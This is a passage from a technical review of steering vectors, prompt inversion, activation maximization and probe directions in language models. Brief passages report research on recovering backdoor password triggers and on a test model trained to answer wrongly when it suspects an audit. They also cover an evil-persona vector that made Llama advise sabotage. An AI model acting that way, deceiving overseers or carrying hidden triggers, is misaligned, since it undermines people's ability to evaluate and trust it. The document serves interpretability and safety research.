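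Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, assembled 715 tasks for comparing such methods: 205 dictionary features to excite, 500 short stories in which a rewritten sentence must change the predicted next word, and 10 models with a hidden trigger to recover. They also improved EPO by periodically freezing the tokens that contribute most and having a second language model rewrite the rest. Among prompts of acceptable fluency, this version produced higher activations than standard EPO on 60 percent of the features, and higher activations than the best examples from a text corpus on 97 percent. Some of the prompts showed errors in a feature's published description. For example, one feature responded mostly to the number 1.

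Recovering triggers was much harder. EPO found one-token password triggers in 5.1 percent of attempts and never found those of two or three tokens. Changing one token at a time brings no improvement until the whole password is in place.

The most recent method puts much less emphasis on fluency. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then refines several separate groups of prompts with gradient-guided replacements. On 486 dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 percent and than EPO on 79 percent. GCG also beat EPO on 63 percent of these features, whereas EPO had beaten GCG on 92 percent in ContextBench. The rankings differ largely because ContextBench compares only fluent prompts, while *ADAPT* compares raw activations.

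Three raters then scored how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference, and the prompts with the highest activations were mostly interpretable even when they were gibberish. This is quite unlike what happens with images, perhaps because tokens, unlike pixels, are already meaningful pieces of text. But the raters could see each feature's description and top natural examples, so they only had to recognize a known pattern, which is easier than discovering one.

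Failed searches are as hard to interpret here as they were with GANs. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation in natural text.

### A strong projection leaves the rest of the state free

Suppose a search succeeds, and the new prompt changes a state from h to h′. If v has length one, the change consists of a part along v and a part u at right angles to it:

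h′ − h = αv + u

Activation maximization rewards a large α and ignores u, which can vary in 2,047 dimensions of a 2,048-dimensional space. Steering adds αv and leaves u at zero. If α is 10 and u has length 30, the prompt found by activation maximization moves the state as far along v as steering at strength 10, but the resulting state is 30 away from the steered state h + 10v. The original prompt's state is only 10 away, so the original prompt is the better approximate pre-image. For a dictionary feature, the search also maximizes a coefficient that the encoder computes, while steering adds the dictionary direction, and the two generally involve different vectors.

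The distinction matters when a prompt also changes the model's behavior. Graham and colleagues tested EPO on a model that deliberately gave wrong answers whenever its prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find such prompts when they optimized for the wrong answers directly. They then trained a probe on examples of the trigger and used EPO to optimize for the probe direction. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100 percent of the time. Inputs that project strongly on this direction therefore trigger the behavior, but they also changed the rest of the state, so the result doesn't establish that adding the probe direction alone would have the same effect. A search for a prompt that reproduces the steered state must also make u small, which makes it an inversion problem again.

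## Searching for a prompt that does what a steering vector does

When a language model's internal states came from a prompt, an exact and efficient method can find a prompt that reproduces them in full. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the method can search for the tokens one at a time, starting with the first. The method fails on steered states, but a prompt might still produce the same behavior through different states.

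### Recovering a prompt token by token

The algorithm, which Nikolaou and colleagues call SIPIT, takes the recorded states at every position of one layer and returns the prompt. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". SIPIT computes the first state for a, b and c in turn, and only a matches the recorded state. It then computes the second state for "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" matches.

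The number of trials is at most the prompt's length times the vocabulary size. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million, although there are about 10^94 prompts of that length. SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 without error, averaging 28 seconds each, even though a tenth of them were random strings. Trying the tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt.

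In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), Słowikowski and Majewski ran SIPIT on another 100 GPT-2 prompts and also recovered all of them. Their own method adjusts a continuous vector at each position and converts it to a token only at the end. It recovered between 67 and 97.5 percent of prompts, depending on how many candidate tokens it checked, and most of its errors involved common function words. Errors were easy to detect because the recomputed states no longer matched the recorded ones after a wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery.

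### Inverting the states of a steered persona

Mishra and colleagues ran SIPIT on steered states from three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. One of their steering vectors was a persona vector, a difference of means that makes a model answer as an evil character. They added it at the middle layer, at a strength they chose by reading the output. Doubling that strength made two of the models produce garbage.

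One of the ten test questions for this vector asked how to get ahead in a career quickly. Llama recommended clear goals, strong skills and a network of contacts without steering, but when steered it recommended sabotage and advised against wasting time on mediocre people. SIPIT recovered the question exactly from the unsteered states. It found no match for even the first token from the steered states, and the same happened with every prompt in every model.

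Mishra and colleagues then made the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position, however far away it was. For the career question, the nearest tokens spelled out the original question, and the model answered it with the ordinary advice. The algorithm also returned most other prompts unchanged, and the rest differed at only a few positions. Stronger steering didn't bring the states closer to other tokens.

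The failure at the first token is less informative than it may seem. The state there depends only on that token, so Llama has only about 128,000 natural states at that position. Chat prompts all begin with the same marker, so they share the same first state. Steering shifts this state along with all the others, but a persona instruction placed before the question can't change it. The instruction therefore fails at the first token even if it closely reproduces the steered states everywhere else.

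### A state unlike any prompt's, or a small shift

Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering produces unnatural shifts that no other prompt can imitate. But their results could also mean that steering moves each state only a modest distance, so the original prompt remains the best approximation of the steered state.

The geometry favors the second reading, at least as an explanation of the recovered prompts. Let h be the original state, v the added vector, and h′ the state that another token would have produced at the same position. The squared distance from the steered state to h is |v|², and the squared distance to h′ is

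|h + v − h′|² = |v|² + |h′ − h|² − 2v·(h′ − h)

The other token is nearer only if v·(h′ − h) is more than half of |h′ − h|², so v has to move the state more than halfway toward h′. Few vectors do this in a space with many dimensions. Llama's states have 2,048 coordinates. If the displacements toward the other 128,000 tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the best aligned of them would have a cosine of about 0.11 with v, and v would have to be between four and five times as long as that displacement to change the nearest token. A random vector as long as v would probably return the original prompt too.

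A match is accepted only if the nearest token is about ten times closer than the next, but this rule doesn't establish how large the shift is. The original token lies exactly |v| from the steered state, so it fails the test whenever the next-best token is less than about 10|v| away. Mishra and colleagues didn't specify in advance how close a prompt would have to come to count as an approximate pre-image.

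The search also covers very few alternatives. It considers only prompts of the original length, and each token choice depends on the earlier ones. SIPIT never tries putting an instruction before the question, the obvious way to prompt for an evil persona, because that would lengthen the prompt and move every later token to a new position. The experiment used three models of about a billion parameters or fewer and ten prompts per vector. It confirms that steered states have no exact match among the prompts tried, but it gives little evidence about how close a better prompt could come.

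Distance also predicts behavior poorly here. The steered state for the career question was nearest to the original question, but the two led to opposite advice. A shift can be too small to change which prompt is nearest and still be large along a direction that affects the later layers.

### Adding examples to the prompt

To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples in front of a question. Each example was another question followed by the steered model's answer to it. They used a vector that affects whether a model refuses requests, and measured how far the activations at the test question and its steered answer were from the steered activations. The distance was smallest with no examples. As they added examples, it grew in Llama but rose only slightly in the other two models.

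This shows that the examples didn't reproduce the steered states, but they may still have moved the activations in the right direction. A long prefix also changes much else about a state, such as its position in the text and the topics that came before. So a prefix could move a state as far along v as steering does and still leave it further from the steered state than it began, like the prompts that activation maximization finds. Comparing how far the prefix and steering each move the state along v would show whether this happened.

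Another of their experiments shows that the same text can occur with different activations. They put a steered answer into the prompt and asked Llama to copy it. Llama copied it word for word, but the activations at those positions didn't match the ones under steering.

### When one added token equals one added vector

A prompt and a vector can have the same effect on the rest of the computation even if the states they create differ. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out when this happens in a single attention head. Such a head gives every earlier token j a positive weight aⱼ, reads a value yⱼ from its state, and outputs the weighted average

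(a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Appending a prompt token p adds aₚyₚ to the numerator and aₚ to the denominator. Steering adds no token. It changes the weight and the value of an existing token t to a′ and y′. The two outputs agree if

a′ = aₜ + aₚ

y′ = (aₜyₜ + aₚyₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

so the steered token has to do the work of both. For example, if token t has weight 1 and value 0, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 4, the steered token needs weight 4 and value 3.

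A suitable vector has two parts. The first moves t's state three quarters of the way to the prompt token's state, which gives the right value because the value is a linear function of the state. That move usually gives the wrong weight, so the second part corrects the weight without changing the value. Zhu and Zhu's condition is that some direction in the state affects the head's weights but not its values. This is easy to satisfy, since a head typically reduces a state with thousands of coordinates to a value with about a hundred, so most directions don't affect the value.

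The steered token's state may be one that no real token could produce, so the result is compatible with the theorem that prompts almost never reproduce steered states. But the result covers only one head and treats all the other states as fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that a vector can replace a prompt in the model as a whole. The weights also depend on which later position attends to the tokens, so a vector that is exact for one position may be only approximate for another. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the new position's distance from the set of cases where the match is exact. In OLMo 3 7B, they found that the mismatch tended to grow as they imitated more prompt tokens or steered more tokens.

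The comparison led Zhu and Zhu to try steering only at the start, as a prompt does. Across four models and five tasks, steering just the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's other abilities. The effect could last long after the intervention, still changing how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. It might persist through the altered state or through the text the model has already written, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two. If the text carries it, most of the steered behavior is the model's normal response to an unusual opening.

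### Fitting a vector to a prompt

Researchers can also fit steering to match a prompt, rather than search for a prompt that matches a vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat a prompt as an intervention and measure what it adds to the activations at each token. They take a response that a model wrote under an instruction, run the model on that response with and without the instruction, and subtract the activations. They found that the instruction added a lot at some tokens and almost nothing at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

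Their replacement lets the strength depend on the activation:

h → h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly to steer each token. The parameters z, w and b were fitted to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the instruction produces.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested the method on three persona traits, which were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. A language model scored how strongly the responses of Llama 3.2 3B showed each trait, from 0 to 100, with the steering strength set so that the text was as coherent as under prompting. At one layer, a difference-of-means vector scored 28.9 and the fitted version scored 66.8. Fitted steering at every layer scored 92.5, about the same as prompting at 91.5. A fitted vector of constant strength did just as well at every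 layer, scoring 95.8. They suggest that the model itself redistributes the uniform steering to the right tokens.

They also provide the standard of comparison that the SIPIT experiments lack. For each method they computed

|shift due to the prompt − shift due to steering| / |shift due to the prompt|

which is 0 for perfect imitation and 1 for no steering at all. As a reference, they calculated the same ratio for differently worded instructions that ask for the same trait. For sycophancy, fitted steering at all layers was closer to the prompted activations from the tenth layer onward than those equivalent instructions were. By this standard, steering can put a model in a state that is about as close to a prompted state as another wording of the prompt would.

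Steering at one layer had a different effect. It moved the activations at that layer further from the prompted ones, giving a ratio above 1, but in later layers the ratio fell below 1. A vector can therefore push a model into a state unlike the prompted one and still lead to similar processing afterwards.

Heyman and Vandeputte's fit barely improved during training for several types of formatting instruction, which suggests that no single direction captures what the prompt does. And because they trained their vectors to be close to a prompt, their result doesn't show that vectors from other methods are close to any prompt.

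### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare the two kinds of control by their effect on behavior alone. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. In Bayesian terms, examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior probability. The two effects then add up on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't:

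log odds = b + am + gNᵖ

In this formula, b is the model's starting point, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The numbers a, b, g and p are fitted to the data. The exponent p allows each new example to count for less than the one before.

The formula can be used to calculate how many examples a given amount of steering replaces. Suppose b is −4, g is 1 and p is ½. Without steering, the model reaches even odds at 16 examples, because the square root of 16 cancels the −4. If steering contributes 2, the model needs only 4 examples. Near even odds, a small change in either the number of examples or the amount of steering can switch the behavior abruptly.

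Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things, using five personas and up to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. That is a close match for only four fitted numbers per persona. However, the formula describes averages over many questions, covers only one concept and its opposite, and fails when steering is too strong. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

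The account explains how a prompt and a steering vector can produce the same behavior while leaving the model in different states. Many states have the same log odds for a persona, and the formula constrains only those log odds. The account also gives a testable estimate of how many examples in an ordinary prompt would have the same effect as a given amount of steering.

### Behaviors that steering brings out better or worse than prompting

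That exchange rate may not exist for every behavior. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with simple role instructions for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. They added difference-of-means vectors at one layer, and GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how well the responses showed each behavior. They report these averages for four of their five categories:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
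|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied widely in the fifth category, style and format. Steering reliably produced double spacing but did worse than prompting at using capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. Naming Marie Curie in a prompt lets the model retrieve facts about her, whereas an average difference between activations may retain only her general manner. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question (44.0 averaged over all trials, against about 80 with prompting) and less coherent (49.3 against about 88).

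Some of this gap comes from the particular method. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on a benchmark of 500 varied concepts in Gemma 2 2B, with scores from 0 to 2. Single-layer difference-of-means vectors scored 0.18, prompting scored 0.73, and their own method, which fits steering at all layers to a prompt, scored 0.87. Bas and Novak also point out that an automatic judge may reward caricature, which would inflate the scores for traits.

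Similar scores don't imply similar mechanisms either. A vector and an instruction can both make a model sound extraverted, but scores based only on the responses don't show whether the model's internal states were alike. Differences in scores also depend on the prompt. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but the prompt was a role instruction, and a better one might have closed the gap.

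### What a successful search would prove

A steering result shows that the layers after the intervention can produce a behavior from some state. Testing whether ordinary prompts also produce that behavior requires trying prompts. Failing to find a prompt that reproduces the steered state doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the behavior, since different states can lead to the same text. A successful search seems more conclusive, but it also needs a control.

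*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* is a forum post about vectors trained only to change a model's later activations as much as possible. In the discussion, one reader proposed checking whether such vectors are natural by searching for a prompt that has the same effect. Another objected that a search over tokens is so flexible that finding such a prompt would be weak evidence that the vector is natural. A third made a similar point about continuous inputs, saying that gradient descent can find embeddings that make even a randomly initialized network output a chosen fact.

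This is a serious objection, because twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 provide about 340 bits of choice, which leaves plenty of room to fit one vector on one question. A search can also move toward trivial solutions. Mishra and colleagues tried an automatic prompt optimizer, which typically produced prompts that quoted part of the steered answer and asked the model to repeat it. These prompts still failed to reproduce the answer, and even a success would have shown only that the model can copy text. Requiring fluent text would narrow the search, but Graham and colleagues found that current methods struggle to combine fluency with a strong effect even for a single feature.

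Testing the prompt on new questions is a better safeguard, because a prompt that only encodes one answer will fail on them. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) reports that a text suffix reproduced the effect of an "answer in German" vector almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. For that vector, ordinary text can also produce the steered behavior, which is expected because chatbots can reply in German when asked. For a vector with no obvious wording, researchers should also run the same search on random vectors of equal length to find out how often it succeeds when there is no concept to find.

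## Why the direction that detects a concept is not the one that changes it

For a simple statistical reason, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one along which the concept varies. Researchers who want to steer a model toward a concept often reuse a probe's weight vector, as if the two directions were the same. Neuroscientists made the same mistake when they began to use classifiers to read brain recordings.

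### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two directions associated with a signal. A filter is a set of weights that extracts the signal from the data. A pattern is the direction in which the data move when the signal changes.

In their simplest example, one electrode measures a brain signal s plus a heartbeat d, and another measures only the heartbeat:

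x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). But when s rises by one, only x₁ rises, so the pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon who took the filter's weights as a map of brain function would think the two electrode sites mattered equally, although the second electrode picks up none of the signal.

A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of these jobs it does. To recover the pattern, Haufe and colleagues compute how each coordinate varies together with the filter's output. For a filter w applied to activations h,

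pattern ∝ Σₕw

where Σₕ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how their coordinates vary together. If all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every filter points the same way as its pattern. The random codes of a GAN have this property, which may be why Shen and colleagues could edit faces by moving codes along probe directions. The activations of language models don't have it.

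For a concept that is either present or absent, let Δμ be the difference of means and Σ the covariance within each class. The linear probe that best separates the classes relative to their spread is the Fisher discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If a share π of the examples have the concept, the overall covariance is Σ plus a term for the gap between the classes, π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying it by w gives

Σₕw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ

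The expression in brackets is a positive number, so the pattern that belongs to the best probe is the difference of means.

Δμ, the difference between the class means, describes the labeled data, which may not isolate the concept. If the polite examples in a data set are also longer than the rude ones, Δμ points partly toward length.

### An example with correlated coordinates

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with

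Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and Δμ = (1, 0)

The concept raises the first coordinate by one on average and leaves the mean of the second unchanged. The discriminant is

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

so the best probe is proportional to (1, −0.9). It gives the second coordinate almost as much weight as the first, because the second reveals most of the noise in the first. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 69 percent of the time, while the probe is right 87 percent of the time.

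The probe direction is a worse steering vector than Δμ because a step of the same length takes the state further from natural activations. The Mahalanobis length of a displacement δ, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), is its size in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. A step of length one has a Mahalanobis length of about 2.3 along Δμ and about 3.2 along the probe direction, which is close to the maximum for a step of length one with this covariance. The value is higher along the probe direction because that direction pushes apart two coordinates that mostly rise and fall together in natural data.

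A full step of Δμ raises the first coordinate by 1, while a step of equal Mahalanobis length along the probe direction raises it by only 0.54 and lowers the second coordinate by 0.49. Yet the step along the probe direction still raises the probe's score by 98 percent of the gap between the classes. The probe's score is therefore a poor measure of steering along its own direction, because it can rise by nearly the full gap when the state has moved little more than halfway.

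### Probing and steering at a fixed side effect

Whether steering a real model works best along Δμ depends on how the later layers respond, which the covariance doesn't determine. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using a family of directions that runs from one end to the other:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

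Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, λI outweighs the covariance and the direction approaches Δμ. As λ shrinks, the direction turns toward the discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker give λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, τ is 1, and the direction is (1, −0.9) at λ = 0, (1, −0.45) at λ = τ, and (1, −0.08) at λ = 10τ. In a real model they can't compute the exact discriminant, because they have fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse.

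The comparison held the side effect equal across all directions, so that none would score better merely because it disturbed the model more. The side effect was the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia.

To study truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and measured how far steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. To study sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the shift from negative words toward positive ones.

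In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, while steering worked best closer to Δμ, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The best probes scored a random example with the concept higher than one without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, and Δμ did so 60 to 89 percent of the time. But when steering truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of Δμ at the same side effect.

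Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test at ten layers per model. The best range for steering lay closer to Δμ than the best range for probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, data set and layer, although the ranges partly overlapped in four of those. The exception was an early layer of Llama where Δμ didn't make the model more truthful. The 60 results come from only three models and two data sets, so they aren't independent, but the pattern is unusually regular.

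The probe direction's weak effect is mostly explained by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ affects the behavior. A direction's effect relative to that of Δμ should then equal its cosine with Δμ, multiplied by how much harder one can push along it for the same side effect. Near the probe end, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so the predicted effect was weak. Across the whole family of directions, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. But the predicted steering was too weak in Gemma, and for sentiment in the other two models, so the part of the push at right angles to Δμ also affects the behavior.

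The exact position of the best steering direction is much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27 to 56 percent more effect than Δμ, and even the best probe steered about as well as Δμ. But in those runs, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while steering acted on a prompt made of the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56 to 31 percent in Qwen. With these estimates, the direction at λ = τ had only 22 to 54 percent of Δμ's effect.

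A probe direction can sometimes steer a model about as well as Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, Δμ raised the rate of that answer by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1.

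### Carrying directions from one model to another

A steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a rule for measuring, so they change differently when the coordinates change. If we double the first coordinate, the displacement (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), but we have to halve the probe's weight on that coordinate to get the same score. This difference doesn't appear when we rotate the space, because rotation changes both in the same way.

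Sadeghi and Becker used this fact to transfer directions between models. They fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. They then applied the map to steering vectors, and the transpose of the map fitted in the opposite direction to probes. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target model's above-chance performance. Transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. The models therefore seem more similar in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

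### Nearly perpendicular directions for the same value

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found an even larger separation between probe directions and difference-of-means directions. They extracted both for four values, such as social justice, from Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 1,255 questions about climate policy. The cosines between the two were 0.01 to 0.09.

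Covariance is probably only part of the reason. The probes learned to detect whether a question involved a value, while the differences of means compared the model with and without an instruction to adopt a persona holding that value. These two contrasts could produce different directions even if all coordinates were uncorrelated.

A cosine near zero between two directions doesn't imply that only one of them can steer a model. In Llama 3.2 3B, Pan and colleagues found that steering with a probe direction made the intended value more prominent in 55.5 percent of comparisons with unsteered answers, against 55.2 percent for a difference of means. After they subtracted the average figure for the other three values, the results were 5.8 and 5.9 points respectively. These results don't support their conclusion that the probe directions are causally inert.

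The difference-of-means vectors for the four values overlapped heavily, so steering toward one value also promoted the others. Pan and colleagues replaced each vector with one that has no component along the other three, which raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. The corrected vectors are filters, since each could be used to read out one of the four directions without picking up the rest. A purely pattern-like direction therefore isn't necessarily best for changing one concept without changing its neighbors.

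### Making a classifier ignore the background

The distinction also matters to anyone who wants a model to stop relying on a concept. Suppose a later layer computes 0.9h₁ + h₂ from the two coordinates of the covariance example. The concept moves activations along (1, 0), which changes the layer's output by 0.9. A test along the probe direction (1, −0.9) would miss this reliance, because the output doesn't change along that direction. Deleting the probe direction from the activations wouldn't remove the concept either, because the class means would still be 0.67 apart.

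Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed this in an image classifier. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their training set the background always matched the bird, so the classifier could predict the labels from the background alone. During training they penalized the classifier's sensitivity along a direction for the background, then measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of the four possible, where it was least accurate.

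Penalizing the discriminant direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 61 percent for a linear classifier and 63 percent for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the penalized direction turned toward the difference of means, which gave more than 94 percent in the main runs with the image features held fixed. As with steering, a wide range of directions gave close to the best results. For the nonlinear classifier, a direction slightly beyond the difference of means was about 1.5 points better than the difference of means itself. The experiment tests how a classifier learns to ignore a concept rather than how to steer a model, but both depend on finding the direction in which activations move.

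Fel and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder contains both kinds of direction, with filters in its encoder and patterns in its decoder. The two can differ when features often occur together. Researchers should therefore use the encoder to detect a feature and the decoder to change it.

### Is a steering vector unique?

Even if Δμ steers well, other vectors might steer just as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many always do. Their proof approximates the model's output as a linear function of the steering vector:

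output ≈ unsteered output + αJv

where the matrix J gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that such a v₀ exists. A language model has far more outputs than activation coordinates, so J may have no such directions. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to satisfy the equation for all of them. To support their claim, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy and found between 57 and 139, out of thousands. However, they used only 200 prompts, whose activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions. Even if natural activations don't vary in some direction, a change in that direction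 may still affect later layers.

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* also computes differences of means for traits such as formality and politeness in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, adds a random perpendicular vector to each, and scores the steered texts for the trait. According to the abstract, the altered vectors were 95 to 100 percent as effective as the originals. But each altered vector still contained the whole original vector, so the result shows that the original tolerates a random addition, which is weaker than finding an unrelated vector that has the same effect.

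The outputs were also far from identical. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v shifted the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, by 54 to 105 percent as much as steering with v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector shifted them more. The first shift was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 times as large in Llama. But we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from the lengths alone, because adding the perpendicular vector moves the state by the length of v, while replacing v with a random vector moves it by about 1.41 times that length.

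These findings are consistent with those of Sadeghi and Becker. If a behavior depends mainly on a vector's component along Δμ, all vectors with the same component along Δμ will score about the same on that behavior, and their other components will show up as side effects. Many vectors can therefore pass a test that measures only the target trait, but limiting side effects rules out many of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath propose other constraints that could single out a vector, such as requiring it to be sparse or to work across several environments, but they haven't tested whether these recover a unique direction.

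### The same vector can have opposite effects

Steering can also work on average but backfire on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured its effect on each input in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) and found that it varied widely. For some concepts, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of inputs. Part of the variation came from superficial biases, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B.

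*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied greatly and were often reversed. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet none was clearly better than the others. This is more direct evidence against a single correct steering direction than adding noise to one vector. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged to make each vector pointed the same way, which one can check before steering by computing the cosines between them.

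Reversals can occur even when a concept has an orderly representation. In the network whose activations lie on a circle, adding the vector (−1, 1) to the state at 0° gives the state at 90°. Adding the same vector to the state at 100° gives a point at about 121°, which is further from 90°.

### Checking what a probe has learned

Probes can also be unreliable, because a probe with enough freedom can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving probes a task whose answers the representation has no reason to encode. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always have label 7 and "run" label 2. The probe can do well on new sentences only by memorizing which word has which label.

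Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 93 percent on the random labels, while another scores 96 and 70. The second is slightly less accurate but far more selective (26 points against 4), so its accuracy is stronger evidence about the representation. They found that linear probes were generally more selective than small neural networks, and that the layer with the most accurate probe wasn't always the one with the most selective probe.

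A control task tests whether the information comes from the activations or from the probe's own training, but not whether the network uses that information. In the circle example, a probe for sin t could be accurate and selective even if the next layer didn't use sin t.

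## How far steering moves a model from its natural activations

If researchers scale a steering vector up far enough, the model starts to write nonsense. The usual explanation is that the steered state lies too far from natural activations for the later layers to process it properly. Testing this requires a measure of distance, and which of two states counts as more natural can depend on the measure.

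### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is the distance from the steered state to its nearest neighbor in a stored collection of natural activations. This distance can be misleading in a space with many dimensions. If natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution with variance one in each of 2,048 dimensions, two of them are typically about 64 units apart, but each is only about 45 from the average. A steered state at the average would therefore have closer neighbors than a real activation does, although practically no natural activations fall near the average.

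A state's Mahalanobis distance is the Mahalanobis length of its displacement from the average activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) computes this distance after reducing the activations to their main principal components, and counts a state as in-distribution if its distance is below the 95th percentile for the example activations. This measure omits any displacement along the discarded components. It also models the activations as a single ellipsoid around their mean, so it can be small where there are no natural activations. For example, if the activations lie evenly around the unit circle, the empty center has a distance of zero, while every natural activation has a distance of about 1.41.

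Local PCA handles curves better. It fits a line or plane to the steered state's nearest neighbors and measures the state's distance from it. This distance, called the residual, does not include movement along the line or plane. For example, if natural activations cover only the part of the circle from 0° to 90°, the nearest neighbors of a steered state at (−1, 1) lie just below 90°, almost on a horizontal line. The residual is then close to zero, although the nearest activation is one unit away.

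The Fréchet distance compares two populations instead of scoring one state. FID is the same measure applied to image features. If the populations have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the usual formula is

|μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Because the formula contains only means and covariances, a Gaussian cloud filling the circle can have a distance of zero from the circle itself. A low value for a population can also hide a few very unnatural states.

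### A diffusion model of activations

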